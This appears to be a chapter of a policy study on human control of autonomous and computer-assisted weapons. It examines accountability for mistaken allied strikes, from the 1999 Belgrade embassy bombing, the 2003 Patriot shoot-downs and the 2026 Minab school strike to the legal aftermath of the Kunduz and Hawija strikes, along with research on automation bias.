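The reviewers Tenet describes were all American, so the bombing does not show that the council missed the error. Ambassadors in Brussels probably would not have found it by reading the same file, but their governments could have asked their own diplomats in or recently back from Belgrade whether they recognised the building. After the bombing, American officials planned to ask other governments where their embassies were.

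Hamre told Congress that of about 900 targets, this was the only one that officials had misidentified while preparing it for approval. He counted 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten of these, the bombs hit the intended target but also killed civilians, as when a train drove onto a bridge just before impact. In three others, people identified the wrong target. Mechanical faults caused two more, and investigators had yet to explain 14. Human Rights Watch later counted 90 incidents in which civilians died, so Hamre's early total was probably too low.

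Tenet and Hamre each accepted blame on behalf of their institutions. In a message to staff a week after the bombing, Tenet wrote that the intelligence agencies bore a significant share of the responsibility and that the Pentagon's checks had failed to catch their mistake (CIA 1999). The CIA dismissed one officer in 2000 and reprimanded six others.

The United States offered immediate voluntary payments to the injured and to the families of the dead, according to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999). It later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building. China at first rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident.

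In an autonomous weapon, the software's criteria for recognising a target serve the same function as that database. A council could approve "attack drones" as a lawful and useful class of target without noticing that the software also classifies light aircraft as drones. Hamre suggested that future target files should state how analysts had located a building, with stricter standards for offices in cities than for oil refineries, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The equivalent file for an autonomous weapon would state how it recognises a target, which similar objects the testers tried and how often the weapon mistook them for targets.

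### Pristina airfield

Two days after the bombing stopped, about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and arrived before NATO's peacekeepers. Clark feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements and take control of part of the province. On 13 June he ordered the peacekeepers' commander, the British general Mike Jackson, to block the runway.

Jackson refused, telling Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him. He thought the gain did not justify the risk of a fight with Russian troops. He consulted the British government, which backed him, and Washington did not insist. Meanwhile, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria closed their airspace to Russian transport aircraft, so the reinforcements never came. The Russians later joined the peacekeeping force.

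In their memoirs, the two generals disagree about who was being reckless. Clark thought the Russians would back down and wrote that Solana had confirmed his authority to act. But even if Clark was entitled to give the order, he depended on British soldiers to carry it out, and their government had kept full command of them. This national check worked without a council decision, and it could stop the action altogether because NATO had no other force ready to block the runway against British wishes.

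This check depended on an officer who understood what the order might lead to and had time to telephone his capital. If Clark could have sent an autonomous vehicle to the runway directly, there would have been no officer to object. If allies want to keep the power that Britain used, they must ensure that the lending state's officers can refuse before anyone activates the weapon, and that the allied commander cannot activate it without them.

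### Libya in 2011

NATO organised its next major air campaign, in Libya in 2011, differently. In March the UN Security Council authorised states to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March. People controlled the strikes, from aircraft or remotely. The North Atlantic Council set the mission of enforcing an arms embargo and a no-fly zone and protecting civilians, but it seems to have left individual targets to the commander, the Canadian general Charles Bouchard, and to the governments whose aircraft would attack them.

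Eight of NATO's 28 members carried out strikes: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. Dutch aircraft patrolled but did not bomb ground targets. Germany did not block the air campaign in the council but took no part in it. National red card holders could refuse particular targets.

This spared the council long arguments about individual buildings, but it gave the governments that flew the strikes more influence over what "protecting civilians" meant. NATO attacked Gaddafi's command centres as well as forces that were threatening towns. Russia and others accused NATO of using the mandate to overthrow him. An ally that disagreed could keep its aircraft at home, as Norway did from August, but it could not easily stop Britain or France from hitting a target.

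In Libya, a national veto usually determined which ally bombed a target, although it could delay the strike when few allies had the right aircraft or weapons. In Kosovo, governments' control of targets could also prevent a strike altogether.

### Checks that could apply to an autonomous force

Governments could carry over the Kosovo controls that worked by category, but those that required someone to look at each target would be much harder to use with a weapon that finds its own targets.

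| Control in 1999 or 2011 | Could it apply to an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|
| Approving classes of target | Yes, if tests show that the software can tell the class from similar objects |
| Reserving places such as downtown Belgrade | Yes, as areas the weapon may not enter or fire into, provided that it navigates reliably |
| Approving each fixed target | Only if someone names the target before launch |
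| Cancelling a mission on its way | Only while a radio link works |
| Refusing a target on behalf of one nation | Only before launch, unless the weapon reports each target and waits |

Time limits belong with the first two. They did not play a large part in target approval in Kosovo, but they matter more for a weapon that keeps searching after people stop watching it.

Approving classes of target, areas and time limits in advance would answer part of the commanders' complaint. Two weeks is a reasonable time to spend on a rule that will cover hundreds of attacks, though it is far too long to wait for permission to attack one building. Commanders would know beforehand what they could strike, and could plan against a whole system of targets without waiting for approval of each one. Governments with objections would have to refuse or narrow the permission at the start, because they would have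 no later chance to object to a particular target.

The casualty limit would need more work. In the border example, suppose again that two light aircraft, each carrying two people, cross the strip each night, and that the battery mistakes 1 in 100 for a drone. The expected number of deaths is 0.04 a night, or four over 100 nights. Under the Kosovo rule, which sent a fixed target to a higher authority at 20 expected casualties, the battery could operate all season without anyone having to ask the council. A limit for autonomous weapons would have to count expected deaths over the whole period of the permission, and be low enough that four civilian deaths would return the decision to the governments.

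## Does a human who approves a machine's recommendation control it?

Several American officials approved a target that turned out to be the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because they all relied on the same wrong location. An operator who approves a computer's recommendation can be in a similar position, with much less time to decide. The operator is allowed to refuse, but the only information for judging the recommendation may come from the computer that made it.

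Governments often respond to worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, as Douer and Meyer point out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). The promise protects civilians only if that human would refuse some attacks, and mostly those that should be refused. Two well-known cases involving American forces tested whether people do this, one in which they had seconds to decide and one in which they had days.

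### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. A British board of inquiry investigated, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the object an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

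A human approved this attack, but the board traced the mistake mostly to choices that other people had made earlier. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, although narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq owned would have been safer. The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled. The crew's training had focused on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

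The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, using the word in an older sense to mean that the battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Without direct links to battalion headquarters, the crew could not see the wider airspace picture, so they had very little information for deciding whether to use their authority to refuse.

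Ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). In his account, the Army had told crews after the first accident to keep their launchers on standby, so that a Patriot could not fire without a human decision. An officer later ordered a battery to make its launchers ready because a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, though there was none. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered an attack.

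The officer who gave the order to prepare had kept formal control of the weapon, but in automatic mode that order had the same effect as an order to fire. The people involved did not realise this in time. A rule that a human must approve each attack would have to specify which action counts as approval.

### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its study of the Patriot in January 2005. The summary described the system's operating protocol as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

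About 60 batteries were in the field, and allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board reasoned that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shoot-down. For example, at an error rate of one in a million, three million observations would produce about three errors. An operator who had worked with the system for months without seeing an error would have had good reason to trust it.

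The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly and that batteries and other sensors did not share enough data. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, made a similar criticism of the training. He thought crews practised routine drills but needed the expertise to recognise when the machine was wrong.

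Neither the British summary nor the board's summary reports that anyone was disciplined. This is consistent with their findings, because there is little reason to punish a crew that follows its rules and training.

But giving operators more control does not always help. When the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain ordered the attack. If the crew had trusted the system's data more, the passengers might have lived.

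### The school in Minab

The planners of the American attack on Iran in 2026 had more time than the Patriot crews and still approved a strike on a school, so lack of time may not be the only reason human approval fails.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Neither the Tomahawk nor the Maven Smart System, the software that helped prepare the strike, is an autonomous weapon. People choose a Tomahawk's target, and Maven is a decision-support system. The United States carried out the strike itself, so the case is evidence about human approval but not about how an alliance shares responsibility.

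Counts of the dead in the school strike range from more than 150 to more than 175. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Military Times reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian officials have also given a figure of more than 175 children and teachers, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

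The Pentagon has been investigating since March. Officials who spoke to journalists anonymously described an accumulation of small mistakes. Their account is all that is publicly known about the findings, and it could be incomplete or reflect their own interests.

The oldest error was in a database. Years earlier, American intelligence had classified the site as part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The old classification therefore remained, and staff fed it into Maven with the other possible targets, even though the school had a public website the whole time.

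The schedule made it harder to catch the error. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. Spending an hour independently checking each of 1,000 targets would have taken 25 people a 40-hour week. That is a small effort for a military of that size, but the attack would have had to wait for them to finish.

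There were also fewer people to check targets. After an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, went from 10 people to 1. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

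Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports a stronger claim from current and former officials, who told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. That may be true of the total even if the programme would not have reduced the harm at Minab. She also reports that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target, so political leaders had loosened other checks as well as cutting staff.

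### How much did Maven contribute?

Palantir's Maven system combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan and coordinate strikes. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets and draft legal justifications. Staff use it after the first intelligence comes in and before the later reviews, so a mistake that passes through it can reach lawyers and commanders looking like a finished recommendation.

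Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data. Palantir similarly says that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake.

Maven could still have contributed even if these statements are true. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Centcom staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they would have expected this. If they did, they may have skipped a check they believed the software was doing, which an investigator looking only for a malfunction would miss.

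Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps the main responsibility for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to understand the tools differently from what the contract says. This is a problem for accountability because the supplier can point to the contract, while the analyst can point to how everyone in the office used the system.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already found some, according to a person familiar with the work. The function should help, but it may also encourage staff to leave even more of the checking to Maven. Centcom would need to tell them exactly which errors the function can find.

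Critics of Maven also cite Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while the software was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures are a reason to be careful with Maven, but they do not explain the Minab strike. The missiles hit the site that the planners had selected, and the mistake was about what the site was used for.

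### What Congress and the United Nations have done

Within two weeks, on 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. The second question is more useful, provided that the answer describes what the human checked. Analysts, lawyers and commanders normally review American targets, so the Pentagon could truthfully say that several people had approved this one.

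The Pentagon answered neither question. It replied that Centcom had appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command and would share the results when the work was complete, according to a letter from House members published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American, although a preliminary military review had already found that US forces were probably responsible.

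Lawmakers then tried several kinds of pressure:

- In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
- In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon said that the investigation was ongoing.
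- On 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth. They asked for the date on which Congress would receive the full findings and wanted an answer by 26 October.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. Officials had described it as nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

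Congress may try to use the annual defence bill to force the release of the final report. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give it the report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation incomplete, so a fixed date would be harder to evade. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* shows that the bill was still under negotiation in early December.

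Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, went further and tried to impeach Hegseth. In one of eight counts, he accused Hegseth of dismantling the safeguards for civilians, and his resolution cited the reported staff cuts made before the school strike. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Hegseth called the charges "partisan policy disagreements".

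The vote is weak evidence of how members judged Minab, because the other counts covered matters such as the legality of the whole war, the seizure of Venezuela's president and attacks on boats in the Caribbean. Democrats could also try again when they take control of Congress in January, as The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) points out.

The most definite public finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. In September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the town of Lamerd on the same day. The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The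 Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and Centcom has denied striking Lamerd, according to *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and a court would also have to decide what a particular commander knew or should have known. But the mission's reasoning is relevant to human approval in general. The law requires verification, and an officer who approves a target without verifying it has not met that requirement.

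### Automation bias in experiments

The staff who expected Maven to catch errors may have shown automation bias. People with this bias follow an automated aid even when better evidence contradicts its output, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid, which was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, about two thirds followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

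Independent evidence helps only if the operator looks at it, so adding a second screen may not be enough to fix the Patriot's problems. The same researchers found in a later experiment that students made fewer such errors if they expected to have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Commanders could apply this by asking crews to explain some of the recommendations they accepted, as well as the ones they rejected.

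Laboratory experiments on students, in which misreading a gauge endangers nobody, may not show how soldiers would behave. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a more military task and a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before they could change it.

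People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

A short introductory course on AI might make an alliance's crews more credulous, but Horowitz and Kahn's study does not prove that it would. The study measured what people already knew and did not train them, and people who have learned about AI may differ in other ways from those who have not. The participants were also members of the public, without the training of a Patriot crew or the fear of an incoming missile.

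People can also trust a machine too little. In later laboratory experiments on a classification task, Douer and Meyer found that participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was better at it. A commander who urged every crew to be more sceptical could therefore cause more mistakes in some units.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model is an attempt to measure how much a human contributes to what a system does. It is based on entropy, a measure from information theory of how hard something is to predict. Call the machine's recommendation *Y* and the final action *Z*. In the simple case where a machine classifies each object as a target or a non-target and a person decides whether to attack, the human's share is

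Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

Here H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the action has no connection with the recommendation.

Suppose that half of the machine's recommendations are to attack and half are to hold fire, and that the operator reverses a fraction *r* of each kind. The actions are then also evenly split, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit, and the human's share is

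−*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂ (1 − *r*)

An operator who reverses 2 per cent of the recommendations at random scores about 0.14, while one who reverses 20 per cent at random scores about 0.72. The second operator has more influence. To see whether that influence does any good, suppose the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of each kind of recommendation.

| What the operator does | ResQu score | Wrong decisions |
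|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 2% |
| Reverses 2% at random | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| Reverses exactly the 2% that are wrong | 0.14 | 0% |
| Reverses 20% at random | 0.72 | 21.2% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 98% |

The perfect operator and the one who reverses 2 per cent of recommendations at random get the same ResQu score, although the first prevents every mistake and the second nearly doubles the number of mistakes. The score measures an operator's influence without measuring whether their judgement is good. It also gives no credit to an operator who carefully checks every recommendation and agrees with all of them. A government that used ResQu alone to prove meaningful human control could reward crews for arbitrary refusals.

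The measure is more useful as a warning. If a crew's score is close to 0, its decisions add almost nothing to the machine's, and officials should find out whether this is because the machine is excellent or because the crew has stopped thinking. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that the human's share is often low even when the human has important functions, including making the final decision. This can be rational, because an operator whose eyes are much less reliable than the machine's sensors should usually follow the machine.

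Their analysis of autonomous weapons assumes that the human and the machine observe different, uncorrelated features of an object, such as its appearance and its radar signature, and that the operator knows how accurate the machine is. It also ignores time pressure. Most of these assumptions failed in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew relied largely on the system's own data and had a minute to decide. An operator with no independent information can raise the score only by guessing, which adds mistakes whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

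ResQu also cannot determine who caused a particular death, because it averages over many decisions. Douer and Meyer describe another model for a single past event. Each person's causal responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would have changed the outcome. If any one of five reviewers could have stopped a strike, *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If it took two objections to stop the strike and nobody objected, *N* is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half.

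These numbers do not have to add up to 1, so five reviewers do not each get a fifth of the responsibility. If any of the people who handled the Minab target could have stopped the strike, that person's part in it is no smaller because others were involved. But causing a death is different from deserving blame for it. A launch crew that had only coordinates had no reason to suspect that a school was there, while an analyst with a recent satellite image did.

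Inquiries are likely to blame the operator anyway, because the operator is easy to identify and made the last decision. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

### Would a human have saved the light aircraft?

After the border shooting, the council might require a person to confirm every slow target before the battery fires. How much this helps depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the operator catches. The earlier example had two light aircraft a night and an error rate of 1 in 100, which gave an 87 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack over 100 nights. If the operator approves whatever the screen recommends, the chance stays at 87 per cent. It falls to 63 per cent if the operator catches half of the mistakes, and to 18 per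 cent if they catch nine out of ten.

To catch nine out of ten, the operator would need information that the battery's software had not used. State C's flight plans and a telephone line to its air traffic controllers would be a good start, and the operator would have time to use them for a single slow object. The screen should also show why the software classified the object as a drone. A confidence figure alone could make the operator's judgement worse. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence rating was 90 per cent.

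The allies could also measure the catch rate before they rely on it. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. State A could run a similar test in exercises by labelling some simulated light aircraft as attack drones and recording how often its crew refused to fire. The exercises would also have to include correctly labelled drones, because otherwise a crew that refused every recommendation would get a perfect score, even though it would leave the town undefended in a real attack.

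If a crew approved 95 of 100 mislabelled aircraft, the council would know that human confirmation added very little protection. It could then keep the strip closed to civilian flights instead of relying on the crew.

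## Who has answered when allied operations went wrong?

Better tests and closed airspace would prevent some mistaken attacks, but not all. Allied forces have made such mistakes for decades with ordinary weapons, and parliaments, prosecutors and courts have examined several of them at length. None of the cases below involved an autonomous weapon, so they are evidence only of how allies and courts have treated responsibility for decisions people made.

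### Whose act was it?

Before a court can hold a government liable for a strike, it has to decide whose act the strike was. Under the legal rule of attribution, the strike may be the act of a state, an international organisation or both. Whoever it is attributed to is liable only if the strike also broke a legal duty.

Article 7 of the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organization* (2011) covers troops that a state lends to an organisation while keeping some authority over them. The troops' conduct counts as the organisation's act if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, wrote the articles. They are not a treaty, but judges often rely on them.

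Under this test a judge has to ask who controlled the particular act, which may not match the chain of command on paper. In Somalia in the early 1990s, several national contingents sought orders from home before carrying out the UN force commander's orders. A UN commission of inquiry found that he did not have effective control over those contingents.

In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights applied a looser test to two complaints about KFOR, the NATO-led peacekeeping force in Kosovo. One concerned undetonated cluster bombs that had killed one child and injured another. The applicants blamed French troops for not marking or defusing the bombs, according to the court's summary. In the other, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR had detained him unlawfully.

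The judges found that the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force and delegated only operational command. The conduct was therefore attributable to the UN, and the court had no power to review it, as the case note *Behrami v. France* (2008) explains.

This test makes it easy for a state to pass responsibility upwards. The Security Council had authorised KFOR but played no part in deciding which fields French soldiers should clear. The court later reached a different result for Iraq in *Al-Jedda* (2011), where it held Britain responsible for detaining a man, because the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the foreign troops.

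In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town that a Dutch battalion was protecting for the UN. The battalion made the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter, leave its compound, and Serb forces killed them. The Dutch government resigned in 2002 after a report on the Srebrenica massacre, but accepted only political responsibility. Nuhanović sued the state, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in his favor in 2013.

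The Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands and the UN could both have effective control over the same conduct, according to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*. It could therefore hold the Netherlands responsible without deciding whether the UN was responsible too. Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013) explains that Article 7 applied because the Netherlands had kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers. NATO members keep the same powers when they lend forces to the alliance.

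The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) added in its press release that judges must make allowance for decisions soldiers make under great pressure in war. In 2019 it ruled on about 350 other men whom the battalion had sent out of the compound. It found that they would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay, so it held the state liable for 10 per cent of the families' losses. A court could calculate liability the same way when an operator had only a small chance of stopping a wrong shot.

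Dual attribution takes away a lending state's best excuse, but the Dutch judgments do not bind the courts of other allies.

### Why NATO itself is hard to sue

Under the Ottawa Agreement of 1951, NATO is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity in a particular case. A separate protocol covers its military headquarters, but in 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court held that SHAPE, one of those headquarters, was immune too, in a dispute over fuel supplies for Afghanistan. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints against NATO because NATO is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the International Court of Justice decides cases only between states.

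A case against the UN suggests that judges would not make an exception to an alliance's immunity because many people had died. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN was immune from a suit by relatives of the Srebrenica victims, as Vlas (2013) recounts in his advice to the same court in *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*. This is only an analogy, because the UN's immunity comes from a different treaty.

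Immunity would matter less if the member states accepted responsibility in the organisation's place, but some have argued against doing so. When an Afghan father took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights over an air strike, Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and Britain intervened. According to the court's judgment, *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), they relied on the Kosovo decision and argued that the Security Council had ultimate authority over the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. If the court had agreed, the father would have had to turn to the UN, which is immune.

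### Kunduz, 2009

The strike in that case took place near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. Colonel Georg Klein commanded the base as part of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). He received operational orders through NATO's chain of command, while Germany kept disciplinary authority over him and his troops.

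ISAF headquarters told Klein's staff that it would send aircraft only if ISAF troops were in contact with the enemy. At about 1:00 Klein declared "troops in contact", although no troops were. Two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to disperse the people around them, but Klein refused. An informant had repeatedly assured his staff that only insurgents were there. At 1:49 the aircraft dropped two bombs on his order.

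In fact the insurgents had brought in villagers to siphon off the fuel. Abdul Hanan, who later brought the case, lost two sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody ever established the number of dead. An Afghan commission counted 99, including 30 civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilians. Germany's federal prosecutor thought that about 50 people had been killed or injured.

ISAF's condition for air support failed because the officer who wanted the aircraft could himself declare that the condition was met. A rule that allows autonomous mode only during a mass attack would have the same weakness if the local commander alone decided what counted as a mass attack.

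The early investigation was not very independent. The first team to inspect the site came from Klein's own base and arrived almost eleven hours after the strike. It found a few destroyed cars and no bodies. Klein took part in some of the interviews over the next two days. ISAF carried out its own investigation but classified the reports.

The political consequences came in November. Franz Josef Jung, the defence minister at the time of the strike, had at first insisted that the bombs had killed only insurgents. The newspaper *Bild* then reported that his ministry had received early evidence of civilian deaths. His successor, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, forced out Germany's most senior officer and a state secretary, accusing them of withholding documents. Jung, who had become labour minister after an election, resigned from that post on 27 November. The handling of information about the strike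 ended his career in government more than the strike itself did.

The Bundestag's inquiry ran from December 2009 to October 2011. It found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and had partly violated ISAF's rules of engagement. It concluded that the strike was not proportionate and that he should not have ordered it. But it called his decision comprehensible, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

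The federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation of Klein and a sergeant on 12 March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. Klein could be guilty of the relevant war crime only if he had been certain that he would cause disproportionate civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed his statement that he had expected none. The prosecutor treated any breach of ISAF's rules as irrelevant because those rules protected civilians more than the law required. An allied council can therefore forbid a strike that no criminal court will punish, which leaves the lending state to enforce the rule through its own discipline. The German army closed its disciplinary inquiry without charges, and Klein became a brigadier general in 2013.

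Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people, or about $510,000 in total. It accepted no legal duty to pay, whereas a war-torts scheme would have given the families a right to the money. Hanan also sued for compensation and lost. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that individuals could not claim directly under international law, and that German state liability law did not cover foreigners whom the army harmed in an armed conflict abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duty, because he could not have foreseen that civilians were present.

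The European Court of Human Rights examined only the investigation. It held that Germany had a duty to investigate, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers in Afghanistan. The judges unanimously found that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the court's press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported Hanan, says the court considered the investigation sufficient despite several oversights. The court expressly left open whether the strike was attributable to Germany, so Hanan still had no ruling on that question more than eleven years after the bombing killed his sons.

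### Hawija, 2015

The campaign against Islamic State had no council, so it should have been simpler to establish who was responsible for a strike. On the night of 2–3 June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed a vehicle-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside caused a much larger blast than the planners had expected and devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. The usual estimate is that at least 70 civilians died, though the Dutch peace organisation PAX and its research partners later counted at least 85.

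The Dutch defence ministry learned within weeks that the strike had probably killed civilians. Later that June the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch attacks. The coalition did not say publicly which country had carried out the strike. In October 2019 journalists from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *NRC* identified the Netherlands, and the next defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, confirmed it in November. She admitted that her predecessor had misinformed parliament, and survived a vote of no confidence.

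Parliament therefore waited more than four years to learn which air force had bombed Hawija, much longer than Congress has so far waited for the Pentagon's findings on Minab. By then Hennis-Plasschaert had left office over a fatal mortar accident in Mali.

An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on its partners' intelligence and had too little information of its own to judge the danger to civilians. It also criticised what ministers had told parliament. The commission worked without video of the strike, which the defence ministry had believed lost but found in March 2025.

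The Dutch red card holder had the authority to refuse the target, but could not use that authority well without knowing who lived near the factory. State A's officer would have the same problem with an autonomous battery if the supplier kept the test results secret.

Dutch prosecutors reviewed the strike and brought no charges. The government spent more than €4 million on projects to help rebuild the town but did not compensate families individually. Some survivors and relatives sued the state.

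### External reviews of the Kosovo campaign

Two international bodies considered complaints about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The first was a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had jurisdiction over war crimes by all sides. In June 2000 it recommended that she not open an investigation into the campaign as a whole or into any particular incident, and she accepted the advice.

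The committee worked mainly from public documents. It put questions to NATO, which answered in general terms and did not address the specific incidents. The committee found too little evidence to justify an investigation, but its limited sources make that conclusion less reassuring, since an investigation might have produced more evidence.

The committee's reasoning on the Chinese embassy bombing is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. It thought the aircrew should not be held responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. A commander who relied on a supplier's faulty test data could use the same argument.

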